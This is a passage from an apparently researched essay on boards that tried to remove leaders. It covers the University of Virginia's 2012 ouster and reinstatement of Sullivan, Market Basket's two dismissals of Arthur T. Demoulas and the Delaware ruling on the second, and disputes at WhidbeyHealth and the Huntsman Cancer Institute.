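Dragas and Kington met Sullivan late on Friday 8 June. They told her that a majority of the board wanted her gone and that she had no support among the faculty, and they gave her 24 hours to sign a separation agreement. The law required more than a majority to remove her, but Sullivan did not test the claim. She told the AAUP that the demand came as a total surprise and that she had thought a public fight would harm the university. On Sunday Dragas, Kington and a third member of the executive committee, Hunter Craig,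 accepted her resignation, to take effect in August.

The announcement quoted Sullivan as citing a "philosophical difference of opinion" with the board. She later said she did not know what the difference was, and that she and Dragas had settled on the phrase because the press release needed a reason. When the faculty asked for a better reason, Dragas answered that personnel matters were confidential. *Minutes of the Special Meeting of the Full Board of Visitors* (Harris, 2012) records that she later blamed the delay partly on non-disparagement agreements with Sullivan. Dragas also had no successor ready. Carl Zeithaml, dean of the undergraduate business school, told the AAUP that she approached him about the presidency on the Sunday before the board made him interim president.

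The faculty senate had only an advisory role in such matters. Its executive council declared a lack of confidence in the board on 14 June, and three days later the full senate backed the declaration by 50 votes to none (Marcus 2012, *Who's boss?*). John Simon, the provost and chief academic officer, had just co-signed a statement, written at Dragas's prompting, that called the board's action "resolute and authoritative". He now told the senate that the board's next steps would determine whether he was still willing to help lead the university.

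On 18 June about 2,000 people rallied silently outside while the visitors met for nearly twelve hours. Sullivan defended her record to the board, accepting the label "incrementalist" and arguing that sweeping cuts from the top would be reckless. After two in the morning the board named Zeithaml interim president, with only Fralin voting against, according to Virginia Magazine's *Timeline* (2012). Kington resigned from the board later that day.

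On 21 June three board members, including Craig, called a special meeting to reconsider Sullivan's employment. UVA Today's *As Deans Ask Sullivan's Reinstatement, Dragas Offers Further Explanation for Her Removal* (2012) reports that on the same day ten of the eleven deans asked for her return. They left out the eleventh, Zeithaml, to spare him an awkward choice. The next morning he suspended his interim presidency until the board met.

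McDonnell also wrote to the visitors on 22 June. In his *Message to the BOV from Governor Bob McDonnell* he refused to tell them how to vote, but he wanted a final decision on Tuesday 26 June. If they failed to make one, he wrote, "I will ask for the resignation of the entire Board on Wednesday." On Tuesday Fralin moved to reinstate Sullivan, and Dragas surprised onlookers by seconding the motion, according to UVA Today's *Sullivan Reinstated, and Attention Turns To Challenges Ahead*. All fifteen remaining visitors voted for it.

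### Dragas's case

Five days before that vote, Dragas was still arguing that the board "did the right thing the wrong way". She listed ten problems, among them shrinking public funding, falling faculty pay, aimless fundraising and a "coming tsunami" of online teaching. She said the university had no long-range plan for dealing with them and that gradual change was too slow.

Several of these problems were real. The state's contribution had fallen from 24 per cent of the university's budget to less than 6 per cent in twenty years. Sullivan herself told the board that November that making faculty pay competitive would add $65 million a year to the payroll, in a speech reproduced in *Resolutions Adopted by the Board of Visitors* (2012). Her record also had flaws. *Anatomy of a Campus Coup* (2012), a New York Times Magazine article, describes a budget reform that dragged on, partly because she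 had hired a provost and a chief operating officer who couldn't get along.

But the complaint about planning was weak. The AAUP found that Sullivan had taken office under explicit instructions not to write a strategic plan, because the faculty were tired of plans that nobody followed up. She had still sent the board a paper on academic strategy in May. Several of the university's schools had years of experience with online teaching, and administrators and professors told the AAUP that Dragas had not informed herself about it. HuffPost concluded from her emails with Kington that the two had based much of their case on a few press articles.

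The AAUP calls the removal "procedurally and substantively arbitrary". The procedural criticism is hard to dispute, since Dragas apologised for how she had handled the removal and the board later called the process "embarrassing and regrettable". It is less clear whether the decision was also wrong in substance. A proper evaluation might have led the board to the same conclusion, and the AAUP concedes that without one the board could not have determined how well Sullivan was doing her job.

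### The revolt and the ultimatum

Virginia's professors could not threaten to leave together as OpenAI's staff did. No rival university had offered to take them all, academic hiring takes months, and a professor who resigns gives up tenure, a strong protection against dismissal. Virginia Magazine's timeline lists only one professor who resigned in protest, the computer scientist William Wulf.

Tenure made it safe for faculty to stay and object. George Cohen, the law professor who chaired the faculty senate, said that without it the faculty would probably not have been so outspoken or persistent. Staff outside the tenure system were more cautious. The UVA General Faculty Council (2012), which represented many of them, voted unanimously for reinstatement, but its minutes record that many faculty had been nervous about speaking out and that the council should discuss job security in September.

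People who stay can also withhold their cooperation. Dragas wanted faster change in teaching, budgets and fundraising, and the deans and professors would have had to carry it out. By 22 June the board had lost the support of the provost, ten deans and its own interim president. Anne Neal, the president of ACTA, the trustees' and alumni group, had emailed the board members on 16 June that "a board doesn't need to get community buy-in". They could legally choose a president without it, but anyone they chose would have had little real authority over a university whose senior staff wanted Sullivan back.

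Major donors were divided. Hunter Smith said she would give nothing more until the board changed, while Paul Tudor Jones, who had recently pledged $12 million with his wife, publicly praised the removal. By 25 June, though, many of the foundations that raise money for the university's schools had asked for Sullivan's reinstatement.

McDonnell could legally carry out his threat. The Code of Virginia lets a governor remove university visitors for causes that include incompetence and gross neglect of duty, and the governor alone judges whether the cause is sufficient. Using that power against a whole board would have been extraordinary. When Governor Abigail Spanberger removed one Virginia Tech visitor, Rocovich, in May 2026, he protested that no governor had removed a visitor for cause in that university's 154 years, according to Cardinal News' *Spanberger fires Rocovich from Virginia Tech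 Board of Visitors* (2026). McDonnell also had an easier way to influence some visitors. He had to decide by 1 July who would fill four seats, including Dragas's, according to a news story that ACTA reprinted.

The order of events suggests that McDonnell did not start the reversal. He wrote his letter the day after the three visitors called their meeting, and he mentioned the meeting in it. He had shown no sign of wanting Sullivan back. On 10 June he thanked her and expressed confidence in the search for her successor, and in his letter he told the visitors to disregard political and media pressure.

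McDonnell's deadline probably still helped Sullivan. Zeithaml's role was suspended, so if the board had confirmed her removal, it would have had to persuade him to resume or find someone else almost at once. Reinstating her settled the matter that afternoon. Reinstatement needed at least eight votes, according to UVA Today. On the day of the vote, many people were still unsure of the result, Inside Higher Ed reports, partly because Dragas had referred to the university's "next president" in a statement on the day the meeting was called. McDonnell had written that he did not expect a unanimous vote, but he insisted that the visitors speak with one voice afterwards. That may explain why even the visitors who had wanted Sullivan gone voted to keep her.

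Marcus calls the protests "the driving force" behind the reversal, and the timing largely supports him. But protest alone had not moved the visitors by 19 June, since they appointed Zeithaml after the no-confidence vote and with a crowd outside. They reopened the question only after two more days of protest, during which Kington resigned and newspapers began publishing his emails with Dragas. The protests most likely won Sullivan a second hearing, and the governor made sure that the board would reach a final decision there.

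### What became of the board's power

Three days after the vote, McDonnell reappointed Dragas, saying she had become the sole target of criticism. Legislators usually confirm such appointments as a formality, but 9 senators and 33 delegates voted against hers. She remained rector until mid-2013, and her relations with Sullivan stayed poor. In February 2013 Dragas sent Sullivan 65 goals for an academic year that was more than half over. Sullivan replied that she had never seen 22 of them, that Dragas had deleted her own most urgent goal of raising faculty pay, and that she did not "care to be set up to fail". Later that month the full board approved the pay rises and a more realistic set of goals. Sullivan remained president until 2018.

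The board had reversed its decision to remove the president. Kington had left the board over the decision, but Dragas, the rector who led the attempt, kept her seat, as did most of the members who had gone along with her. The board also kept its power to dismiss a president, which the Code of Virginia still allows with a two-thirds vote. In November 2012 the board changed its rules to prevent a rector from acting as Dragas had. It raised the executive committee's quorum from two to three and required the approval of a majority of the whole board, at a meeting, before anyone could ask a president to resign. These changes restrained the rector more than the board, and might make a future removal harder to overturn because members would have to commit themselves openly first.

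Some of the pressure for the new rules came from the university's accreditor, a private association of colleges whose approval helps determine whether students can get federal aid. In December 2012 it placed the university on warning for a year because it feared that a minority could control the board and found the faculty's role in governance unclear. ACTA complained that the accreditor had exceeded its remit, but the US Department of Education found no breach of federal law (Johnson 2013, *Dept. of Education says U-Va. accreditor did not break federal laws*). The accreditor lifted the warning in December 2013, and its reviewers cited the rule on requested resignations (UVA Today, *Agency Moves U.Va. Back to Unblemished Accreditation*).

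Sullivan's successor, James Ryan, left under pressure from outside the university. In 2025 the US Justice Department was investigating the university's diversity programmes. Blue Virginia's *New Article, “How to Destroy a University”* (2025) quotes an article that calls this part of an "unprecedented and remorseless campaign". Ryan announced on 27 June that he would resign, saying that if he fought to keep his job, other employees would lose theirs and research funding and student aid would be at risk. In 2012 Sullivan's supporters needed to win over eight board members to reverse her removal. Ryan's supporters could not have saved him that way, because even a united board had no power to stop the federal government.

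## Market Basket, 2014 and 2025: the same chief executive removed twice

Market Basket is a family-owned supermarket chain in New England, known for low prices and for sharing profits with its staff. Its directors have dismissed its chief executive, Arthur T. Demoulas, twice. After the first dismissal, in 2014, employees walked out and customers stayed away. He returned about two months later, when he and his sisters agreed to buy out the relatives who had opposed him. In 2025 a different board dismissed him, but this time the stores stayed open and he did not return.

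Market Basket's two removals of its chief executive come close to a controlled comparison, which isn't possible for OpenAI's dismissal of Altman because nobody can rerun it with a better-prepared board. The company, the leader and the main complaint were the same both times. The comparison is imperfect because the company changed hands in between and the 2025 directors planned with the events of 2014 in mind.

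Much of the evidence comes from *Post-Trial Opinion* (Laster, 2026), the Delaware judge's ruling on the second removal in DSM HoldCo v. Demoulas. Laster ruled for the directors after a three-day trial with nearly 500 exhibits. He disbelieved Demoulas on several points, so his account of disputed conversations mostly follows the directors' version.

### The revolt of 2014

Two branches of the Demoulas family owned the chain and had fought over it in court since 1990. Each branch had two seats on the seven-member board, and they chose the other three directors together. Arthur T. Demoulas became chief executive in 2008. He ran the business well and saw little need for a board, telling the directors in 2012, "There's only one boss in the company."

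According to Laster, a relative who had usually sided with Demoulas changed sides in June 2014. This gave the other branch of the family, led by his cousin Arthur S. Demoulas, a majority of the votes, and it promptly replaced two directors. The new board dismissed the chief executive for failing to give it information or to meet its members when asked. He later admitted under oath that he had not provided what they asked for. The board also dismissed two other top executives, according to NHPR's *Market Basket CEO Ouster Brings Protest* (2014).

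The revolt took some weeks to build. On 18 July more than 2,000 people rallied at the headquarters in Tewksbury, Massachusetts. The organisers said they hoped to stop work at the warehouse and all deliveries to the 71 stores (WBUR's *Market Basket Workers Rally In Support Of Ex-CEO* (2014)). Two days later the board's new co-chief executives, Felicia Thornton and Jim Gooch, dismissed eight senior employees, including some of the protest's leaders. By then deliveries had stopped and some stores were running out of food, GBH News (2014) reported. Many suppliers refused to fill orders. In early August a crowd estimated at up to 12,000 filled a company car park (Maine Public's *Crowd Estimated at About 12,000 Gathers in Market Basket Rally* (2014)).

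Market Basket had about 25,000 employees, but a few hundred drivers and warehouse workers were enough to cut off fresh food to every store at once. Customers could easily shop elsewhere, and many did on principle. Unlike OpenAI's staff, the employees had no other company waiting to hire them all, and they put pressure on the owners by stopping the revenue. The company lost hundreds of millions of dollars in sales and came close to bankruptcy.

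Demoulas proposed in July that he and his three sisters buy out their cousins, and the two sides reached a deal on 27 August. According to Boston 25 News, the price was $1.6 billion for 50.5 per cent of the company, which implies a total value of about $3.2 billion. The buyers borrowed the money. Lorries were back at the loading docks before business the next morning, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Market Basket sold to ousted CEO Arthur T. Demoulas*. The employees had no vote and could not force a sale, but each week of the stoppage reduced the value of the majority's shares, and the one obvious buyer was Demoulas, whom the staff were willing to work for.

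Demoulas has always denied leading the walkout, but Laster did not believe him. Before the dismissal, Demoulas had asked his top lieutenant more than once whether they could get store managers to lock the doors if the other branch removed him. Laster compared him to Henry II, whose knights killed Thomas Becket without being ordered to. If Laster is right, the walkout was a poorer guide to what employees thought than it seemed. Still, a chief executive can't order customers to shop elsewhere, so much of the support must have been real.

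The board's power did not meet two of the three conditions for survival. The new owners reversed the decision, and the family branch that had made it lost its board seats along with its shares. The legal right to dismiss the chief executive remained, and the next board to use it had the support of Demoulas's sisters.

### Replacing the board, 2019 to 2024

After the buyout each sister held about 20 per cent of the shares and Demoulas 28 per cent. A trust for the siblings' fourteen children held the rest. Demoulas went back to running the company as before and began calling his sisters "non-working shareholders". When asked about the directors of those years, he could not think of a time they had voted against something he wanted.

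The sisters, Frances, Glorianne and Caren, together had enough votes to replace the whole board at once, but they did it gradually. They elected Steven Collins, an investment manager, in February 2019, and Jay Hachigian, a corporate lawyer, in early 2021. Demoulas refused to meet either man before his election. Afterwards he would not give them his mobile number and told them that he did not use email or text messages. In 2023, after they had met him to try to ease tensions, he wrote a letter, copied to every shareholder, claiming that they would "erode and eventually destroy" the company. That October the sisters elected Michael Keyes, who worked in property investment.

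The three outsiders now had a majority on a board of five and could lawfully have dismissed Demoulas that day, but they waited 23 months. In April 2024 they joined a unanimous vote to give him a bonus and a pay rise because the business was doing well. In a private report card that month, Collins gave him an A for running the company, a B for payments to shareholders and a D for his handling of the family, succession and communication. Hachigian listed four options: do nothing, sell the company, let one family sell its stake, or replace Demoulas now. For the last option, he noted a possible "significant operations disruption, but lower risk than doing this later".

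Glorianne, who most wanted peace with her brother, persuaded them to try a list of requests first. They worked it out with Bill Shea, the director closest to Demoulas, and on 22 August 2024 the board voted three to two to hand Demoulas a written copy. Shea, who had agreed to support the list, voted against giving it to him. It had five items:

- Demoulas would provide annual and quarterly budgets.
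- The board would approve any capital project above $10 million before he committed to it.
- The heads of the main departments would present to the board.
- The company would not celebrate the 2014 walkout.
- His children would not succeed him, and he would help the board find someone else.

Laster found that the directors presented these as serious proposals, not orders. Four were easy to meet, and anyone could check whether Demoulas had met them. The company had already produced annual budgets from 2019 to 2021, when a lender required them, but Demoulas stopped the practice once the company repaid the loan. Succession was harder. He wanted his daughter Madeline or his son T.A. to follow him, but he had refused to bring either to a board meeting, and at the trial he acknowledged that both were inexperienced.

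Over the next five months Demoulas changed very little. A publicity campaign for the anniversary of the walkout went ahead. He brought no managers to meetings. When the finance chief offered to start on a budget, Demoulas said they would discuss it later, and they never did. In November the directors learned, minutes before the public, that the company had bought a site in Scarborough, Maine. They objected to hearing about such decisions after he had made them. They had no great objection to the purchases themselves, since Hachigian testified that he never worried about Demoulas wasting money on them. The Scarborough project continued without him, and the store was due to open on 6 November 2026, according to WCYY's *Market Basket Sets Grand Opening Date For Scarborough, Maine, Store* (2026).

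On 3 January 2025 the sisters removed Terry Carleton, one of Demoulas's two remaining allies on the board. Six days later Demoulas asked each director in turn whether they would dismiss him despite the company's results. Hachigian and Collins said they would, depending on the circumstances.

### Preparing for another walkout

That month Hachigian asked Stephen Bebis, a close friend of Caren, whether he would act as interim chief executive if necessary. He had not discussed this with the board. He and Collins also asked a recently retired executive whether staff would walk out or customers would boycott the stores "if anything happened to Arthur". The man doubted it, and Hachigian took him to mean that Demoulas's lieutenants might try but would fail.

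Laster's footnotes identify the retired executive as a witness named Trainor, the same lieutenant whom Demoulas had asked about locking the doors. He is probably the Tom Trainor who told the July 2014 rally, "We can shut this company down". These directors had turned to him for news of the staff instead of relying on the chief executive. He was a good source because he knew how the last revolt had worked and no longer depended on Demoulas for a job.

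In March the three directors replaced Shea as chair with Hachigian, and Demoulas called them "incompetent" and "classless" and left the meeting. In April Frances's son Michael, who ran the delicatessen and seafood departments, told Collins and Hachigian that Demoulas's lieutenants were pressing store managers to be ready to choose sides. The retired executive had heard the same. The directors then found out that Demoulas, without asking the board, had paid employees $15 million in bonuses to thank them for 2014.

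They hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel and three public relations firms, and drafted letters and press statements. On 16 May they formed an executive committee of themselves with the board's full powers, leaving out Shea because they expected him to tell Demoulas what they were planning. On 27 May the committee voted to suspend Demoulas on full pay while Quinn Emanuel investigated. It also suspended his two chief lieutenants, Joe Schmidt and Tom Gordon, his two children and his brother-in-law. The next day Hachigian and Collins delivered letters by hand. The company announced the suspensions and accused Demoulas in its press release of planning a work stoppage in retaliation for the board's attempts at basic oversight (Market Basket, 2025). The full board ratified the committee's decisions on 30 May, with Shea abstaining.

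Paid suspension has some practical advantages over dismissal. It took Demoulas out of the building, but he might still return, so his supporters had no final decision to protest against. Nobody lost wages. The directors could see how employees reacted before committing themselves, and could have taken him back without conceding they had been wrong to dismiss him. He stayed on leave for 15 weeks.

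Suspending the lieutenants at the same time fixed a weakness of the 2014 removal. The earlier board had dismissed two executives along with Demoulas, but several people who later organised the protest kept their jobs for another four weeks. By the time the co-chief executives dismissed them, the lorries had stopped. In 2025 the people most likely to organise a walkout lost access to the stores and the staff on the day the news broke.

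The directors did not appoint Bebis or anyone else as interim chief executive, and experienced managers ran the company together. *What's happening inside Market Basket?* (Chesto, 2025) quotes a headquarters employee who supported Demoulas and complained that "There's no one in charge", and another who said that colleagues were so upset they felt ill. Hachigian told Chesto that sales in the previous week were higher than a year earlier and that no store had been disrupted. One week's sales, reported by the board's chair, are weak evidence, but a walkout like that of 2014 would have been impossible to hide. The lack of a replacement may have helped to prevent one, because in 2014 the employees had demanded that the new bosses go.

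### From suspension to dismissal

Demoulas's supporters tried to start a revolt. Two of the suspended lieutenants visited more than 25 company sites to win over staff, though the board had barred them from company property. The company eventually obtained an injunction against them. Demoulas's spokeswoman, Justine Griffin, ran a campaign whose website published contact details for the directors and his sisters, who then received death threats. On 1 August the Boston Globe printed an opinion article calling for a boycott, and the campaign repeated the call.

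Few people acted on it. In July, GBH News (2025) found customers in Chelsea, where the first rally of 2014 was held, asking what Demoulas wanted them to do. Two dismissed executives had told the public that where to shop was a personal choice. After Demoulas himself was dismissed in September, some shoppers talked of a boycott, according to Retail Brew (2025), and a member of Congress wrote to the board on his behalf. But customers did not desert the stores as they had in 2014, and Laster found that the company was performing well without him.

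Quinn Emanuel delivered its 36-page report on 2 September, after interviewing the directors and 24 current and former employees. The firm concluded that Demoulas had "condoned, and more likely orchestrated" a plan for a walkout and boycott if the board dismissed him. Laster notes that neither Demoulas nor his lawyers ever disputed the report's conclusions. Two former federal prosecutors led the inquiry, but they were not independent of the directors, who had hired Quinn Emanuel that spring to advise them on their dispute with Demoulas. The firm later represented the directors at the trial. The report is therefore better evidence of what employees told the investigators than of who was right.

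The two sides tried mediation before a retired Delaware judge on 3 and 9 September. WestfordCAT's *Rep. Trahan questions Market Basket board's decision to fire CEO* (2025) carried a statement from Demoulas's side that the board had never negotiated in good faith. When the talks failed, the board voted unanimously to dismiss Demoulas without cause. Unanimity was easy by then because the sisters had removed Shea in August. Food Trade News (2025) reported that the board named Don Mulligan, the finance chief, as interim chief executive. Mulligan had worked at Market Basket for 42 years.

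The board remained strict with Demoulas's supporters. On 30 September Sue Dufresne, an employee of thirty years, received a letter dismissing her for making unauthorised statements to the press, according to Tewksbury Carnation's *Market Basket Board Fires Sue Dufresne* (2025).

### The business judgment rule

Without waiting for Demoulas to sue, the directors asked the Delaware Court of Chancery to confirm the dismissal under a statute that lets it decide quickly who holds an office in a company. The court took seven months to rule. By then the employees had long since decided to keep working, so the judgment mainly protected the directors from a later challenge.

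Delaware courts first ask whether the directors had the legal power to make a decision and used it in the proper form, and then whether they used it consistently with their duties to the company. By the time of the trial, nobody disputed the first point, because the bylaws let the board dismiss the chief executive without cause.

On the second point, courts normally apply the business judgment rule. They presume the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. Unless someone disproves one of these presumptions, a court asks only whether the decision was rational. Laster quotes an earlier judgment that called the rule "something as close to non-review as our law contemplates". If directors close a profitable shop because they honestly expect a new road to take away its customers, the rule protects them even if nobody ever builds the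 road.

Demoulas argued that the three directors had acted in bad faith to help his sisters. Because he raised this as a defence and a counterclaim, he had to prove that at least two of the three were not independent, had been careless or had acted in bad faith. If he had done so, the court would have applied its strictest test, entire fairness, which requires directors to prove that their actions were fair. These directors had not tried to prove that, so Demoulas would have won.

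Demoulas also argued that the court should examine the suspension and not the later dismissal, because anything he did over the summer was a response to the suspension. Laster accepted that starting point for the sake of argument, and Demoulas still lost. Bad faith means deliberately pursuing a purpose other than the company's interests, so the case depended on what the directors believed. They could be wrong about the walkout and still win. Laster wrote that "only time will tell" whether their decisions turn out well. Adam Slutsky, a partner at the law firm Goodwin, called bad faith "a high bar to reach" (Goodwin, 2026).

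Two other parts of the ruling matter to any board that wants to prepare in secret. Some earlier Delaware decisions had suggested that a chief executive who could use his own votes or powers to block his removal was entitled to a warning. Laster considers them wrongly decided and no longer good law. In his view, directors need not announce in advance what they will raise at a regular meeting, but they may not deceive a colleague about it. Goodwin's *There's Only One Boss* describes this as an important clarification. Laster also allowed the directors to exclude Shea because they had rational grounds for thinking he would pass on what he heard. Shea's exclusion lasted less than three months, and Laster warned that a director might have a strong claim if he were shut out for much longer by a committee that had in effect replaced the board.

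### Demoulas's case and the directors' mistakes

Demoulas claimed that his sisters resented the fame he gained in 2014, wanted more money from the company and filled the board with people loyal to them, according to WBUR's summary of his counterclaim (2025). He defended his way of working at the trial, testifying, "We do a lot of things here that aren't by the numbers" (Bloomberg Law, *Grocery Chain CEO Claims Ouster Followed Dispute Over Budget*, 2025).

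He had some evidence. In August 2024 Hachigian told the sisters' children that it was "your decision" who managed the company. Frances later thanked him by text for "going the distance with us". Four months before presenting their list, the directors had raised Demoulas's pay without mentioning any complaint. The business had also done very well under him, with annual sales of almost $8 billion.

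Laster read Hachigian's remark as simply describing who held the votes. He also found that the sisters often disagreed, and that Hachigian and Collins had held Frances back when she wanted to go faster. A plot to install directors who would remove Demoulas on command seems unlikely, since Collins was elected six years before the suspension. Money is also a weak explanation for the suspension, because by 2024 the board had already committed to paying shareholders $630 million for 2021 to 2025, after negotiations that included Demoulas.

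The directors' own conduct had faults. After the January 2025 meeting, Hachigian deleted from the draft minutes a statement by Demoulas that he was open to other successors, and replaced it with a statement that Demoulas had shown no willingness to change his position. Laster called the edit "questionable" and a "misstep". Keyes told a reporter that Demoulas was said to have threatened to "burn it all down", but at the trial Keyes could not remember who had told him this. The three also hired lawyers and publicists for the company without authority, although the committee and the board later approved the hiring.

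The directors handled the walkout rumours worse. They spoke publicly of "credible allegations", but Hachigian conceded that he could not judge how credible the reports were and had not tried to check them. One report came from Michael, whose mother had wanted him "at the top of the list" if anything happened to Demoulas. Laster held that the directors could rationally trust Michael, and they never promoted him. But they had suspended six people based on two second-hand reports and a suspicious bonus.

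The directors had spent years asking for a budget and for meetings with the company's managers, and a board that can get neither cannot oversee the company. That was a proper reason to remove Demoulas, even though he was a successful chief executive, and it does not depend on those rumours. It is uncertain whether the company will be better off without him. The 2014 board had a similar reason, since Demoulas admitted withholding information from it too, so the merits of the complaint cannot explain why only the second removal lasted.

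Demoulas decided not to appeal. In a statement that InsideLowell's *Demoulas Will Not Appeal Court Ruling* prints in full, Griffin said that the courts "overwhelmingly favor decisions made by a Board of Directors" and that Demoulas would keep trying to put things right by other means. Mulligan retired within days of the ruling, and the board made Chuck Casassa president. According to CBS News, Casassa started at the company as a bagger in 1976, at age 14.

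The decision stood, the directors kept their seats and nobody reduced their powers, so this time the board's power met all three conditions. Market Basket's employees had seen a dismissal fail completely in 2014, yet they kept working after the next one. This differs from Mailath and colleagues' model, in which one failed order makes later orders fail too. A failed first attempt need not make a power permanently ineffective, at least when different people use it the second time.

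### What else had changed

The owners who dismissed Demoulas in 2014 had a majority of the shares and still failed, so the most obvious rival explanation for the 2025 result, that his sisters held 61 per cent, is not enough. The two majorities differed in their willingness to sell. In 2014 one side of a divided family could buy out the other, and a stoppage that was ruining the business gave both a reason to agree. By 2025 the relatives who had helped Demoulas buy the company opposed him, and their board said repeatedly that the company was not for sale. Collins had put its value at $4.8 billion or more. At that value, the sisters' shares would have cost about $2.9 billion if the company had little debt, and Demoulas would have had to raise the money without their help.

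The cause had also become less appealing. Thomas Kochan of the MIT Sloan School of Management, who wrote a case study of the 2014 revolt, told the Boston Globe columnist Leung in June 2025 that he did not expect another. He thought a family quarrel over succession was "too abstract" to move customers and ordinary employees. Leung added that after years of inflation shoppers would be slower to give up a cheap supermarket. Demoulas had stood for low prices and good jobs in 2014, against owners who wanted higher profits, but in 2025 he was 70 and wanted one of his own children to take over. At least one of his old lieutenants had also retired.

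Kochan's forecast suggests that 2025 might have been quiet however the directors had handled it. But he made it a few days after the likely organisers were suspended. They later visited more than 25 sites, so they evidently thought a revolt was possible, and nobody can know what they would have achieved from inside the company. The suspensions probably made a walkout harder to start. It would also have been harder to win, because the sisters refused to sell. Even empty stores would have brought Demoulas back only if the sisters gave in, and they had spent six years building a board that would stand up to him.

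## Hospitals: four decisions against executives and medical staff

Physicians have much the same power over a hospital as the drivers and warehouse workers had over Market Basket in 2014. The board appoints the chief executive and approves the budget, but the hospital earns most of its money from patients whom doctors admit and treat. A small or remote hospital may take many months to replace a doctor who leaves.

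Doctors at American hospitals also have their own organisation. "Medical staff" often means this formal body of practitioners who may treat patients at the hospital, not the whole workforce. Its members elect officers, adopt bylaws and discipline one another, and California law protects their right to govern themselves. Doctors in a dispute with a board therefore already have elected leaders and a way of voting, whereas OpenAI's employees had to organise their revolt over a weekend.

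A dispute in Oregon in 2026 illustrates the influence of medical staff. In February, PeaceHealth, a hospital operator, announced that it would replace a local group of 41 emergency physicians with a company from Atlanta. Jim McGovern, the executive responsible, said that the medical staff had no say in this. *'No confidence in leadership'* (Eckert, 2026) reports that in a vote of no confidence in McGovern and the chief medical officer, 93 per cent of the 367 ballots went against them. In April the medical staff called for McGovern's removal, and PeaceHealth put him on leave the next day (OPB, *PeaceHealth places top Oregon executive Jim McGovern on administrative leave*, 2026). By May it had dropped the Atlanta company and was negotiating a new contract with the local group. The doctors' votes do not fully explain the reversal, because PeaceHealth changed course during a trial over whether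 its plan was legal (OPB, *With ApolloMD out, PeaceHealth changes its plan*, 2026).

### WhidbeyHealth

WhidbeyHealth is a public hospital district on an island in Washington State, and local voters elect its five commissioners. On 22 January 2026 the commissioners voted three to two to dismiss the chief executive, Nathan Staggs. The majority were James Golder, James Canby and Mark Borden, a doctor at his first meeting as a commissioner. They also removed the board's president, Marion Jouas, and gave the post to Golder, who had lost it to her a few months earlier. Then they named an interim chief executive whose CV Jouas had never seen.

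The session was public, and the news spread through the hospital while the commissioners were still meeting. Doctors and nurses filled the room, threatened to quit and talked of recall elections. Borden began to change his mind. According to the South Whidbey Record's *Hospital board fires CEO, reverses decision during dramatic meeting* (2026), an executive of HealthTech, the company that managed the hospital, then called Golder and Canby into the hallway. When they came back, Golder announced a vote to rescind the dismissal. The board also reinstated Jouas as president.

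The board had hired HealthTech in 2022 on a five-year contract. The company supplied the chief executive and the finance chief, who were its employees but reported to the board. In June 2025 Jouas and another commissioner complained in a letter to HealthTech that its involvement had become "invasive and over-controlling". The company's chairman wrote back, denying this and saying that HealthTech could dismiss Staggs too. He added that the contract barred Staggs from working for the hospital for a year after leaving the company. Whidbey News-Times' *Hospital, HealthTech at odds as board eyes contract* (2026) describes both letters.

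That disagreement may have decided the vote. Borden said afterwards that HealthTech's managers had told him they were going to dismiss Staggs anyway, so he thought the board's vote was a formality (South Whidbey Record's *Two hospital commissioners resign in wake of controversy* (2026)). HealthTech did not answer reporters' questions about the meeting, and Borden had an obvious reason to blame someone else. But the company's executive had attended the closed session about Staggs, and Jouas publicly asked how HealthTech already had a replacement ready.

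Golder said he acted because Staggs was running the hospital "into the ground". The finance chief told the same meeting that the hospital had enough cash for 27 days, up from 11 a year earlier. That was still a thin reserve, and Rookstool (2026), who was the medical staff's elected chief and supported Staggs, conceded in *Sound Off* that the hospital faced serious financial challenges. The commissioners had good reason to worry about money, but they did not discuss it before they voted. Staggs had also accused Golder of unethical conduct, and he called the dismissal retaliation. Another commissioner, Kirk Gasper, agreed with audience members that the three must have conferred in private beforehand, which Washington's open meetings law forbids. The board had the power to dismiss Staggs but may have used it unlawfully.

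Golder resigned the next day and Canby the following Monday. Soon afterwards, 94 members of the medical staff met and declared confidence in Staggs and none in HealthTech. Borden, who had voted to dismiss Staggs, wanted to resign as well. By his account, Staggs asked him to wait because losing three commissioners at once would have made them much harder to replace, so he stayed until June. Whidbey News-Times' *Third WhidbeyHealth board member resigns this year* (2026) reports that his departure would leave the board with more appointed than elected commissioners.

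In July the board ended its arrangement with HealthTech and hired Staggs directly. The hospital paid no buyout, avoided about $644,000 in remaining fees and freed Staggs from the one-year ban, according to the South Whidbey Record's *WhidbeyHealth saves $644,000 in HealthTech exit* (2026). The board's power to dismiss did not meet the first two conditions for survival, since the commissioners reversed their decision and two of them left over it within days. But nobody reduced that power, and the board no longer shares its chief executive with a company that claims its own right to dismiss him.

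An earlier board dismissed another chief executive, Ron Telles, in 2022, and the dismissal stood. The medical staff had already voted no confidence in Telles, and a new finance chief had found serious problems that nobody had reported to the commissioners.

### Huntsman Cancer Institute

The Huntsman Cancer Institute is part of the University of Utah. Jon Huntsman Sr., a billionaire businessman, paid for its founding, and his family's foundation supplies about a third of its budget. On 17 April 2017 the university's president, David Pershing, and the head of its health system, Vivian Lee, dismissed the institute's director, Mary Beckerle, by email. Pershing reinstated her eight days later.

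The formal power belonged to the administrators. The university's trustees had no authority over personnel, though their executive committee knew of the decision and supported it, according to KSL's *University of Utah reinstates fired Huntsman Cancer Institute CEO*. The Huntsman Cancer Foundation could not veto a dismissal, but it had a contractual right to be consulted. Deseret News (2017) published a letter in which Pershing later apologised to Huntsman for failing to consult the foundation "as provided in the Current Agreements".

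Pershing and Lee gave no public reason, but their emails show a long argument over money and control. The family believed the university owed the institute $13.5 million a year, while the administrators thought they were already paying too much. In February Pershing asked Lee whether they could meet the family's demands but "take total control of all cancer operations". In March the foundation proposed an agreement under which Beckerle would report to Pershing instead of Lee and have more power to hire. Pershing did not sign it. The Salt Lake Tribune obtained the emails through a public records request and quoted them in *Newly released emails show University of Utah president sought 'total control'* (2017). One of Huntsman's sons owns the paper, so its choice of quotations calls for some caution.

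The administrators had a reasonable case for closer control. Under Lee, who wanted all the university's hospitals and clinics to work as one system, costs had fallen slightly each year while those of most neighbouring university systems rose. A former clinical director of the institute said that cancer centres seldom report directly to a university president. But these points concern how to organise the university, and they don't explain why Beckerle had to be dismissed without warning.

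Faculty members started an online petition for her reinstatement, and about 100 people marched to deliver it two days after the dismissal. A letter of support eventually drew more than 3,600 signatures, but that number doesn't measure staff opinion if outsiders could sign too. The university's doctors were divided. The head of paediatrics started a rival petition supporting Lee, and at least 12 other department heads signed it, as The Salt Lake Tribune (2017) reported.

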